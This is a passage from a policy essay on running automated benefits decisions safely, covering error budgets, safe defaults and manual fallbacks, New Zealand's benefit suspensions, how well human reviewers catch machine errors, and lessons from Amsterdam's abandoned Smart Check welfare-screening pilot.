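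It is harder to establish whether states are refusing more valid claims. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that some states have made SNAP harder to obtain, partly to reduce errors, and that participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million people since the law passed. But the law also narrowed eligibility directly, so the fall doesn't show how many valid claims states refused. APHSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* points out that the 2025 rates mostly describe the period before the law, so they can't settle the question either. There are also signs that states are trying to fix their errors. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports a survey of state agencies in which most were already analysing the causes of their errors and many planned to add staff to work on them. They will have less federal money for this work, because the same law halves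 the federal share of administrative costs to 25% in October 2026.

SNAP is a good model for measuring errors, with random samples, independent checks and published results, but a poor one for responding to them. The error rates appear about nine months after the year ends and the resulting charge to states comes more than a year after that, too late to stop a fault in progress. Because the charge is for the benefits themselves, it also gives a hard-pressed state a reason to cut access or even leave the program. FRAC notes that Congress created the quality checks in 1977 to diagnose problems and guide improvement. Thurgood's policy explicitly rules out punishment, which matters because, as the SNAP scale shows, people under a financial threat look for the easiest way to improve the number. An agency running a trial should set separate error budgets for wrongful refusals and wrongful payments,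 so that staff cannot meet one by exceeding the other.

### The objection that rights cannot have a budget

Many lawyers and claimants would object to any error budget, because a benefits law entitles every eligible person to the benefit, not just 99% of them. An official who sets a budget of 200 wrongful decisions appears to have accepted in advance, on behalf of strangers, that 200 people will lose what the law gives them. Benefits to others don't make up for that loss. If a new system pays 19,000 families a week sooner and wrongly cuts off 200, those 200 gain nothing, and adding up everyone's gains and losses treats separate people as if they were one person making a trade. An error budget could also encourage an agency to take more risks. Google treats a reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum, since a team that greatly exceeds it has passed up chances to release new features.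 An agency that thought this way would treat having fewer errors than allowed as room to risk more.

Defenders of error budgets reply that a budget only sets how many errors trigger a halt of the whole system. It doesn't excuse any of those errors, and the agency owes each person wronged the same correction, back payment and apology. Without a budget, the agency would still make mistakes, as every benefits office does, but it would have made no commitment to stop at any point.

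This reply works well against the charge that a budget permits errors, provided the agency immediately repairs every error it finds, even when budget remains, and never counts unused budget as savings. The reply also shows why a limit of zero for every kind of mistake would be impractical. Such a limit would stop the system at the first error and, if applied to caseworkers, would close their office too.

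The reply is weaker against the complaint that the agency has exposed people to a risk they did not choose. Suppose the old process wronged 300 people a quarter and the new one wrongs 200. They will not all be the same people, and someone whom a caseworker would have treated correctly may now lose a benefit. The agency can justify the change to that person only by pointing to the risk they faced beforehand. If everyone's chance of a wrongful decision fell from 1.5% to 1%, each claimant had reason to accept the new system before knowing how their own case would turn out. If the chance for people with irregular incomes rose from 1.5% to 5%, the agency cannot offer them that justification, however much the total improved. The moral case for an error budget therefore depends partly on setting separate budgets for groups. It also requires that claimants gain something. If the new system wrongs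 as many people as before and only saves the agency money, claimants have taken on the risk of a new kind of failure for someone else's benefit.

The reply fails for irreversible decisions because it relies on putting things right for each person afterwards. Nor does it justify using a rule that has no legal basis. An error budget is for mistakes in applying a lawful rule, such as a misread payslip or a wrong match between two people with the same name. Robodebt's income averaging could not legally establish a debt without further evidence, so the proper limit on debts raised that way was zero.

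## Planning what happens when the system is wrong, unsure or switched off

An agency that halts its system because the error budget has run out still has claims to decide the next day. It needs to settle beforehand what happens to each person's case, who will do the work, and whether they can do it fast enough. It needs the same plan for a supplier's outage and for everyday cases in which the software runs normally but cannot determine the right answer.

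### Keep paying or stop paying

A safe default is what happens to a person's case when the system is unsure, wrong or switched off. For example, when a check flags a benefit recipient whose circumstances may have changed, the agency can either keep paying while it asks for evidence or stop paying and ask. Continuing to pay costs money when the person turns out to be ineligible, while stopping hurts people who are eligible.

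In this invented example, the agency flags 1,000 people who each receive $250 a week, and a check takes four weeks. If the agency keeps paying during the check, it overpays each ineligible person by $1,000, later recovers a quarter of that and loses $750. If it stops paying, it eventually repays each eligible person in full, but by then they have faced bank charges, expensive loans and late rent, and staff have spent time on complaints. We value this harm, including the staff time, at $500 per eligible person.

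| Share of flagged people who are ineligible | Loss from keep paying and ask | Harm from stop paying and ask |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $37,500 | $475,000 |
| 20% | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| 40% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 60% | $450,000 | $200,000 |

If *p* is the ineligible share, *L* the loss on each ineligible person and *H* the harm to each eligible one, stopping is cheaper only when *p* exceeds *H* / (*H* + *L*). Here that break-even share is 500 / 1,250, or 40%. It depends heavily on *H*. If one eligible person in twenty loses their home, at a cost of $20,000, the average harm rises by $1,000 and the break-even share rises to 67%.

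Faster checks strengthen the case for continuing payment. Suppose the $500 of harm consists of $200 that falls on the person at once and $75 for each week the check takes. A two-week check halves the loss to $375 but reduces the harm only to $350, so the break-even share rises to 48%.

An agency can estimate *p* by fully checking a random sample of flagged cases. It should estimate it separately for each reason a case is flagged, because a payroll record of a new job is much better evidence of ineligibility than an unanswered letter.

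The calculation treats a dollar lost by the treasury as equal to a dollar lost by a family with no savings. It also leaves out the law, which may forbid the cheaper option. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required welfare agencies to offer a hearing before they stop payments. Nor does the calculation account for people who will never answer if there is no consequence for not answering, so an official eventually has to decide those cases. Continued payment can also leave an honest but ineligible person in debt, which the agency could prevent by writing off whatever it overpaid during its own delays.

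### What each fallback needs

Software that abstains decides only the cases it can handle and passes the rest to staff. The US Social Security Administration introduced a version of this on 13 December 2025 for people applying online for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and no other benefit. Software checked each claim for discrepancies and completed the "standard" ones without staff. Technicians decided the others, some of them in the older claims system, which the agency had kept running.

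Abstention depends on a reliable way to recognise doubtful cases. Staff can audit a fixed list of criteria, but a language model's confidence score is harder to interpret. In an exploratory experiment, *Beyond accuracy* (2026) used scores extracted from a model to choose which outputs went to human reviewers, but cautions that nobody had validated those scores as measures of confidence in the final answer. Abstention also can't catch errors in cases the software doesn't treat as doubtful. Robodebt's income averaging produced a definite figure for every mismatch, so it had no uncertain cases to refer for review.

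The agency must also keep enough staff hours for the cases that come back to caseworkers, which are the hard ones. If caseworkers averaged 20 minutes a case when they handled everything, the hardest tenth might take 45 minutes each. A team sized for 20 minutes a case would then have less than half the hours it needs.

Reverting to an older rule means going back to the previous model or to the checklist that came before it. This works only if the agency has kept the old software running, supplied it with data in the format it expects, and updated it whenever the law changed. If the old version still applies last year's income limits, for example, it will produce new wrongful decisions. Running it on a sample of current cases every month would show whether it still works. Reverting cannot fix a fault in data that both versions use, and the older rule must also be lawful.

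A manual process needs people who can decide a case from the beginning, a way to read case records while the main software is down, current paper forms, and a counter or phone line to receive them. A caseworker who has spent two years approving a tool's suggestions may struggle to calculate an income without it. Manual decisions also contain errors. McCulloch, in *Almost a quarter of beneficiaries paid incorrectly*, reports that New Zealand's social development ministry assessed only 77.6% of a sample of clients correctly in 2023/24, against a target of 95%. The ministry blamed complex cases and the number of systems staff had to use.

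### When the queue outgrows the staff

Suppose a tool clears 9,000 of the 10,000 cases an agency receives each week, and 20 caseworkers clear the other 1,000. When the tool stops, the backlog grows by 9,000 a week, reaching 18,000 after two weeks. After a simple outage, the tool may clear the backlog within hours of coming back. If the agency switched it off because its decisions were wrong, staff may have to work through those cases by hand. If overtime let them clear 500 extra cases a week, that would take 36 weeks.

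Woods calls this condition saturation. Automation brings a team closer to it if managers cut staff to match the few cases the tool leaves for people.

No agency will keep 180 spare caseworkers, but a good safe default reduces the number it needs. Suppose 8,000 of the weekly cases are renewals and 2,000 are new claims. If the agency extends every renewal at its current rate during the stoppage, staff have to decide only the new claims straight away, and the backlog of those grows by 1,000 a week. Twenty trained people borrowed from other teams would stop that growth. If 3% of the renewals should have ended, paying those 240 people costs 240 × $250 = $60,000 in the first week and $120,000 in the second, when another 240 join them. Staff still have to check the renewals later, but nobody due for renewal goes without money in the meantime.

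An overloaded office also gets more calls, because applicants who give up usually ring again, having nowhere else to go. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, studied the call centre where Missouri's SNAP applicants complete a compulsory interview. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. If 1,000 people call, abandon 32% of attempts and redial until they get through, the centre receives about 1,470 calls. Nearly half of all refusals came from missed interviews and similar procedural failures, not from ineligibility, and a federal judge ruled that the failures violated applicants' right to due process.

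The standard staffing formula, Erlang-A, assumes that callers who hang up never call back, so it recommends too few staff when they do. An agency that plans a manual fallback should count repeat contacts as well as cases. It should also expect to need the fallback when demand is highest. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the share of American unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52% in the pandemic, when a surge in claims overwhelmed state systems.

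### New Zealand's suspended benefits

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) overloaded its staff in 2026 even though it had not switched any system off. A law that took effect on 2 March requires it to check at least once every 52 weeks that people on certain payments still qualify. The checks cover about 330,000 clients a year, and MSD suspends the payments of anyone who does not respond in time. According to NEWS WIRE's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), the bill's explanatory note said that automated decisions would run parts of the reviews and free up staff. But staff had to process most of the replies and could not keep up. Some people returned their forms on time but lost their payments because the deadline passed before anyone had dealt with the forms.

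MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) admits that the ministry misjudged the workload. It expected a third of respondents to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. Fewer people than expected used the online forms, and a fault in email alerts added to the load. MSD carried out about 137,000 reviews in the 27 weeks to 10 September, or roughly 5,000 a week. An office staffed for changes in a third of those reviews could have handled about 1,700 changes a week, but about 4,000 arrived.

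The backlog led to suspended payments for 2,460 people on main benefits, whose arrears averaged $390, and 11,990 people on supplementary payments, whose arrears averaged $140. Some people were in both groups, and some had their payments restored before their next payment was due. MSD could not identify the people affected from its reporting systems, so staff went through 51,000 files one by one.

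A separate mistake cost 16,270 pensioners their Winter Energy Payment, a seasonal supplement. MSD had meant to exempt the payment from suspension but left the clause out of the legislation, so the system applied the law correctly and still produced the wrong result. Spare staff would not have prevented this error. Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days* reports that a staff member queried the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the payments began, but senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, 105 days later.

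The staff union's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (Public Service Association, 2026) blames ministers for handing a rushed law to a workforce that had already lost hundreds of colleagues. The union describes the law change as "processed by real people" and fears that more automation, with fewer people overseeing it, will cause mistakes on a larger scale. According to Waatea News' *Welfare Warning*, the ministry says its automated decisions follow simple rules and involve no generative AI, though they can stop a benefit in some circumstances.

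The Public Service Commission's *Agency Change Activity as at 21 May 2024* (2024) reports a reduction of 713 people at MSD since December 2023, when it had the equivalent of 9,482 full-time staff. That does not establish that the cuts caused a backlog two years later, and MSD's published findings attribute the backlog to the forecast without mentioning the cuts. Both explanations could be partly right, because a larger workforce might have prevented the backlog despite a bad forecast.

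Continuing payments by default until someone had read the claimant's form would have protected everyone caught in the backlog, however wrong the forecast was. The agency is responsible for any delay after a form arrives, so payment should continue during that time. According to Waatea News, the review recommends protecting the Winter Energy Payment in law, improving quality checks between policy and implementation, monitoring more closely after launch, and having workload assumptions independently challenged. Those measures would make a repeat less likely, but none would keep a main benefit in payment while the claimant's form waits in a queue.

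### How often reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

Many agencies treat the official who reviews a tool's output as their fallback. Recent experiments suggest that reviewers catch only some of the tool's mistakes, and that wrong advice can make them less accurate than they would have been without it.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence to benefits work. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, which the researchers had set to be right between 53% and 100% of the time. The best chatbots raised average scores by 27 percentage points, from 49%. But on questions where the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, unaided caseworkers were right 38% of the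 time, and seeing the wrong suggestion cut that by 18 points. On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or almost zero. These caseworkers were advisers covering many programmes, not the officials who decide claims, and the questions were harder than their daily work. Specialists might do better, although years of experience made little difference within the group.

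When software makes fewer mistakes, the ones left can be harder for people to spot. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces. Each volunteer judged three genuine matches and nine false matches that commercial software had made at three levels of strictness. Volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer at the strictest settings, where the software makes fewer errors and those that remain involve people who look very alike. The researchers chose the most similar pairs at each level, so the results are closer to a worst case than an average.

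In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and asked education experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors (29% of the smaller ones and 55% of the largest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If those rates held in a benefits office where a tool made 10,000 decisions and got 2% wrong, reviewers would catch 88 of the 200 errors. They would also query 980 correct decisions, so only about one query in twelve would find a real mistake.

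Human reviewers do sometimes overrule the software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendation 70% of the time, and other studies in which people often overrode the software. But overrides only help if reviewers pick the right cases, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. It also cites work by De-Arteaga and colleagues on a child welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when its displayed score was wrong.

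Staff enthusiasm cannot replace such measurements. Magesh and colleagues used real past cases to test a language model that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims in Colorado. Examiners rated it highly, but those who used it worked no better or faster than a control group without it.

Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would not be a fallback for an outage, because checking a finished decision takes a few minutes, while making one means gathering the evidence and applying the rules. An agency should therefore measure its fallback capacity by how many cases staff can decide without the system, rather than how many of its outputs they can approve.

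### Depending on a supplier's model

Language models make an agency dependent on a supplier in a way that older systems did not. The agency usually reaches the model over the internet, on computers the supplier runs. The supplier can have an outage, retire the model, or replace it with a version that produces different answers.

A second supplier helps with outages only if the two do not share infrastructure. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* analyses a failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many other firms' services, after a file used to detect bots doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it. Two AI suppliers that both relied on such a network could fail together. Prompts also need to be tested on the second supplier's model in advance, because prompts written for one model may work badly on another.

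An agency can guard against silent changes by pinning the model version, which means its software requests one specific release instead of whatever the supplier currently offers. This works only until the supplier retires that release, so the contract should guarantee enough notice to test a replacement. Colorado avoided the problem by running open models, whose files anyone can download, inside the agency's own secure environment. The main reason was to protect claimants' data, but this also meant that no supplier could withdraw the model. An agency that does this has to maintain the computers and may have to accept a less capable model.

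Before an agency changes versions of its AI system, it should retest on a stored set of cases whose correct answers experienced staff have agreed on, and compare the results case by case as well as on average. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of AI help with SNAP, two models from the same company, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 76.93% and 74.90% in October 2026. If every answer were either right or wrong, a two-point gap could mean the models differed in correctness on as few as 2% of cases or as many as 48%. An office that switched between them could have similar overall accuracy but make wrong decisions for a completely different set of people.

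Agencies should compare the old and new versions of a system case by case. Suppose an agency runs both on 1,000 stored cases, and the new version corrects 40 of the old one's errors but introduces 25 of its own. The net gain of 15 is less than two standard errors (√65 is about 8), so it could be luck. Staff should examine the 25 new errors closely whatever the total, since they may all concern one group, such as people with irregular incomes. *Beyond accuracy* also recommends repeating unchanged runs, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If two runs of the old version differ on 20 cases, 20 differences between versions are weak evidence of a real change. Staff must also update the stored answers whenever the rules change.

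### Rehearsing a switch-off

Chaos engineering means deliberately breaking parts of a running system to find out whether the rest keeps working. Netflix popularized it with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. The engineers predict that customers will notice nothing, cause the failure on a small scale, and stop at once if the prediction is wrong.

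Rehearsal matters because an off switch helps only if staff know when to use it. Surfing Complexity describes an outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025, when automatic health checks kept removing healthy machines from service. Engineers fixed that problem by manually turning off the automatic removal, but they had no written procedure for another part of the recovery and had to improvise. Amazon repaired the original fault by 2:25 a.m. but did not restore every service until 3:01 that afternoon.

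A benefits agency cannot break things at random, because a server doesn't miss its rent. It can start with a discussion of who would do what, then switch off a test copy of the system and have staff decide old cases whose outcomes are already known. Only then should it try a small live drill, under conditions that keep claimants safe:

- The drill uses only renewals, and payments continue at the current rate until staff finish.
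- It avoids the days before a payment run, and staff on urgent claims take no part.
- The tool keeps scoring the same cases in shadow, with its results hidden from the staff involved.
- If any case is still undecided after two days, a separate team takes it over and the drill ends.

In the capacity example, the agency relied on 20 borrowed staff clearing 50 cases a week each. It could test this by taking 100 renewals away from the tool for one day and giving them to ten of those staff, who should clear ten each. If they finish only 60, because two had lost access to the old software and the paper form was out of date, the 20 would clear 600 cases a week instead of 1,000, and the backlog of new claims would grow by 400 a week. The hidden scores also let the agency compare the tool with staff who have not seen its answers.

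A drill this small cannot reveal saturation, because it leaves out the ringing phones and the people calling back for the third time. The agency needs a larger exercise for that, with copies of old cases and simulated calls, sized for a bad week. The cases must also be realistic. If MSD had rehearsed with forms that matched its own forecast, a third of them with changes, the staff would probably have coped in the rehearsal. Two hundred genuine replies would have exposed the mistake in the forecast, because if the true share were one third, there would be almost no chance of finding changes in close to 80% of them.

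## Running the pilot as an experiment that is allowed to fail

A pilot is worth running only if its result could persuade the agency to drop the system. That requires the agency to write down beforehand what would count as failure and to keep the old process running for comparison. In an unusually well-documented case, Amsterdam carefully built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it.

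### The order of work

An agency should take the work in this order, because each step finds faults that would do more harm in the next one:

1. It writes down its question and its comparator, the process against which it will judge the system. "Does the model work?" is too vague to end a project. "Does it send fewer sound applications to investigators than caseworkers do, and find at least as many faulty ones?" can come back as no.
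2. It tests the system on past cases. This harms nobody, but the agency knows the true outcome only for cases that staff chose to examine.
3. It runs the system in shadow on new cases, which staff decide without seeing the scores. A separate team then re-examines a random sample of the cases the system flagged and of those it did not.
4. It writes a stopping rule, which sets the conditions for a halt, names the person who must act and settles what happens to open cases.
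5. It runs a small live trial with a cap on numbers, while the old process handles comparable cases at the same time.

Shadow running can't show how people will react. Staff may rely on a label once they see it, applicants may withdraw when an investigator writes to them, and extra flags may give investigators more cases than they can handle. A live trial should test for these effects after shadow running has established that the model is accurate enough.

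### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Investigations may delay payments. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites a city policy adviser's figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted the model to prompt fewer investigations than its caseworkers did, with a higher share of them justified and less bias.

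The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

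The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists, describes two weaknesses in this data. If caseworkers had wrongly judged one group more often, the model could learn to do the same, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. Staff had also labelled more than half of the training cases "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

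The city then ran what it called a pre-pilot, applying the model to applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city tested its caseworkers for bias too, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

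Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If it had used the last row instead, it would have concluded that the model was unfair to Dutch applicants. No adjustment can equalise every row when the share of faulty applications differs between the groups.

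To correct the bias, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among the faulty applications, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and among the sound applications they did the reverse. The model then wrongly flagged both groups almost equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody in the city had measured, widened.

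### Half of the cases or seven in a hundred

A model that does well on a sample in which half the cases are faulty can do badly on ordinary applications, few of which are faulty. Suppose a model catches 70% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 25% of sound ones. These rates are illustrative, though the second is close to the original Smart Check's rate for Dutch applicants.

| Per 1,000 applications | Half are faulty | 7% are faulty |
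|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 500 | 70 |
| Faulty ones the model flags | 350 | 49 |
| Sound ones the model flags | 125 | 233 |
| Share of flags that are right | 74% | 17% |

The model is the same in both columns. In general, if *p* is the share of applications that are faulty, *s* the share of those the model catches and *f* the share of sound ones it flags:

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

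When *p* is small, most applications are sound, so even a modest *f* produces more wrong flags than right ones. At a *p* of 7%, this model would have to flag only about 5% of sound applications, instead of 25%, for half of its flags to be right.

The same arithmetic applies to the threshold. Suppose a score of 0.56 is an accurate probability in data where half the cases are faulty. The odds are 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. In ordinary applications the starting odds are 7 to 93, or 0.075, instead of 1 to 1, so the odds fall to 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, a probability of about 9%. An application would need a score of about 0.93 to be as likely faulty as sound. Lighthouse Reports thinks the pilot's threshold was too low and says the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would also have let more faulty applications through.

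Amsterdam's staff flagged 7% of applications, however, and the true share of faulty ones could be higher or lower. If fewer than half of the investigations found anything, staff confirmed problems in less than 3.5% of applications, but they also missed some. If the true share were 3%, only 8% of this model's flags would be right. The city would have needed random audits to learn the true share. The Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit gave similar advice on re-examining people already on welfare. Its report, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), recommends combining risk profiles with random samples, since a profile that learns only from the people it selected keeps reinforcing its earlier selections.

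### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag led to an actual investigation. Accounts of the pilot's dates differ. The city's project account on Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives April to July, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

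The accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening. The Algorithm Register's description fits the second account better. Every application goes to the model first, then an enforcement officer checks the flagged ones and income staff process the rest, which they can also refer for investigation. People therefore handled each application only after the model had sorted it, so the city had no independent caseworker judgment to compare with the model's.

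The city had built the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The city gives a more favorable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Both accounts could be true if the city counted wrong flags as a share of all flags. Suppose caseworkers flag 112 applications and 60% of the flags are wrong, while a model flags 200 and 55% are wrong. The model's flags are more accurate, but it leads to needless investigations of 110 people instead of 67. An agency should decide before the trial which of these measures it will use, preferably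 the number of people wrongly investigated, because that is closer to the harm.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

### What a concurrent control would have added

A concurrent control is a comparison group that goes through the old process during the same months as the pilot. Amsterdam had caseworker results from an earlier period and model results from 2023, so any change in the applicants, the rules or the investigators between those periods would look like an effect of the model.

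The cause of the reversed bias is hard to identify. In the pilot the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged earlier. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants may have changed, or the investigators, who decided in both periods which flags were wrong, may have judged some groups' applications differently. If caseworkers had screened half of the 2023 applications, the city could have checked whether their errors followed the same pattern that summer. If the patterns had matched, the model would probably not have been the cause.

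The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a relative gap of 22%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.9 percentage points, so the 3.3-point gap is 1.8 standard errors. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about one of every 13 pilots of this size. The city would have needed about 4,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting such a gap.

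Screening every application twice would have been even more informative. The model and a caseworker would each give a verdict without seeing the other's, and investigators would check a random sample from each of four groups: applications flagged by both, by only the model, by only the caseworker, and by neither. Since the two screens would agree on most applications, nearly all the information about which is better would come from the cases where they disagree. The city could have done this in shadow, checking on paper without contacting anyone.

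It also needed a fresh set of applications after the reweighting. When data scientists adjust a model until it passes on one set of cases, they learn only how it performs on that set. A second pre-pilot would have taken a few months and might have revealed the new bias before any applicant was investigated because of it.

### Randomising people, offices or start dates

Randomly assigning cases to the old or new procedure makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. In most legal systems an authority must treat like cases alike, so the agency may randomise the procedure but not the entitlement, and both groups must have the same eligibility rules and appeal rights. The agency also needs a legal basis for the new procedure, which Robodebt's income averaging lacked and no trial design could have provided.

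Randomising people, in practice by randomising their applications, gives the clearest answer for the fewest cases. It is feasible when software can send each application to one process or the other. It works badly when the same caseworkers handle both, because habits they learn from the model affect their other cases. It also carries the highest legal risk, since two neighbours with identical claims may get different treatment in the same week. Amsterdam had made such comparisons before. HvA, the city's university of applied sciences, describes an experiment with about 5,250 claimants that ran from 2018 to 2021 under the national welfare act. Some managed their own search for work, some got extra attention and some got the standard guidance. The same alderman wrote in the foreword to HvA's *Naar een werkzame bijstand* (2023) that he was proud of the experiment. It mostly offered people help,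 which is easier to justify than allocating investigations by lot.

Randomising offices suits a change that staff have to learn together, such as a new interview procedure. Everyone at one counter gets the same treatment, which is easier to explain and to defend in court. The drawback is a less precise estimate, because applicants to one office resemble each other. With 200 applications from each of eight offices and a correlation of just 0.02 within an office, the variance of the estimate rises by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5. The 1,600 applications then carry as much information as about 320 independent ones. An agency with only a handful of offices can't learn much this way.

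If the agency randomises start dates, every office eventually gets the system, in an order drawn by lot, and the offices still waiting serve as the comparison. This is usually the easiest design to defend, because the agency can't train everyone at once and a lottery is a fair way to choose who goes first. But the comparison weakens as fewer offices are left waiting. The schedule is also based on the assumption that the system is worth having everywhere, so the agency should make each new start depend on the results so far.

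Asking people to volunteer, the approach preferred in the American memorandum on federal AI, avoids many of the legal problems. The European AI Act, as adopted in 2024, generally requires informed consent when a provider tests a high-risk system under real conditions. But volunteers are a poor sample for testing a system that detects errors, because people who know something is wrong with their application have good reason to decline. Consent works better for systems that can only help applicants, such as one that finds missing documents.

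### Writing the stopping rule

Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 4% of applications. A trial might count the model's wrongful flags in each block of 200 applications and stop if there are 15 or more. A model as good as the caseworkers would produce about 8 per block and reach 15 in 1.5% of blocks. A model that wrongly flags 10% of applications would produce about 20 and reach 15 in about 90% of blocks. Over eight blocks (1,600 applications), the chance of stopping a satisfactory model grows to about 11%. This trade-off favors claimants, because stopping a sound model causes the agency some delay, while continuing with a bad one deprives people of their income.

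The agency learns that a flag was wrong only after an investigation. If investigations take six weeks and 90 applications arrive each week, the model will have screened another 540 people before the first block's results are complete. The rule therefore also needs an early signal, and the share of applications flagged is available on the first day. A 7% flag rate would produce about 6 flags a week, while the illustrative model above would produce about 25. A rule that paused the trial at 15 flags in a week would almost certainly have caught such a model in its first week.

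Amsterdam did have a condition. According to the city's project account, the alderman stopped the pilot because the city could not prevent unintended discrimination with certainty. No trial could have met that condition, whether it had 1,600 people or a million. A usable condition would specify how large a gap between groups the city would tolerate, how sure it had to be, and how many applications it would need to find out. Without these numbers, officials decide after they have seen the results, when a minister who has announced savings may press them to continue.

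A stopping rule should also guard against gradual changes to the procedure. If staff change the threshold, drop a check or add a new data source, they are testing a different system and the count should restart. A pilot's results apply only to the procedure it tested, which matters when schemes such as Britain's Child Benefit checks expand.

### The case for never running the trial

In late 2021 Amsterdam presented its plans to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on work and income. After several meetings, the Council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory. The Council estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and considered it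 disproportionate to process everyone's personal data to find them. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The city responded by removing age and other variables from the model and taking more care with personal data. It also argued that the model would spare people needless investigations and that it treated almost all groups more equally than caseworkers did. In a letter that October, the city government wrote that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable, because that would ignore their benefits (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the Council had been too emotional about the welfare system ever to approve.

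Part of this dispute was factual, and on that part the Council's instinct was sound. When few applications are faulty, most flags will be wrong unless the model is very accurate. The pilot also increased investigations, as the Council had feared. The city's claim that investigations would fall was reasonable to test, but shadow running could have tested it without affecting anyone's application. The city had a good case for its pre-pilot, but a weaker one for going live before checking the corrected model on new cases.

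The rest was about whether a government may score citizens for suspicion at all, which no trial can settle. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. If he was right, better results would not have helped. Elected politicians should decide such questions before the money is spent, but the council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had scheduled for the launch.

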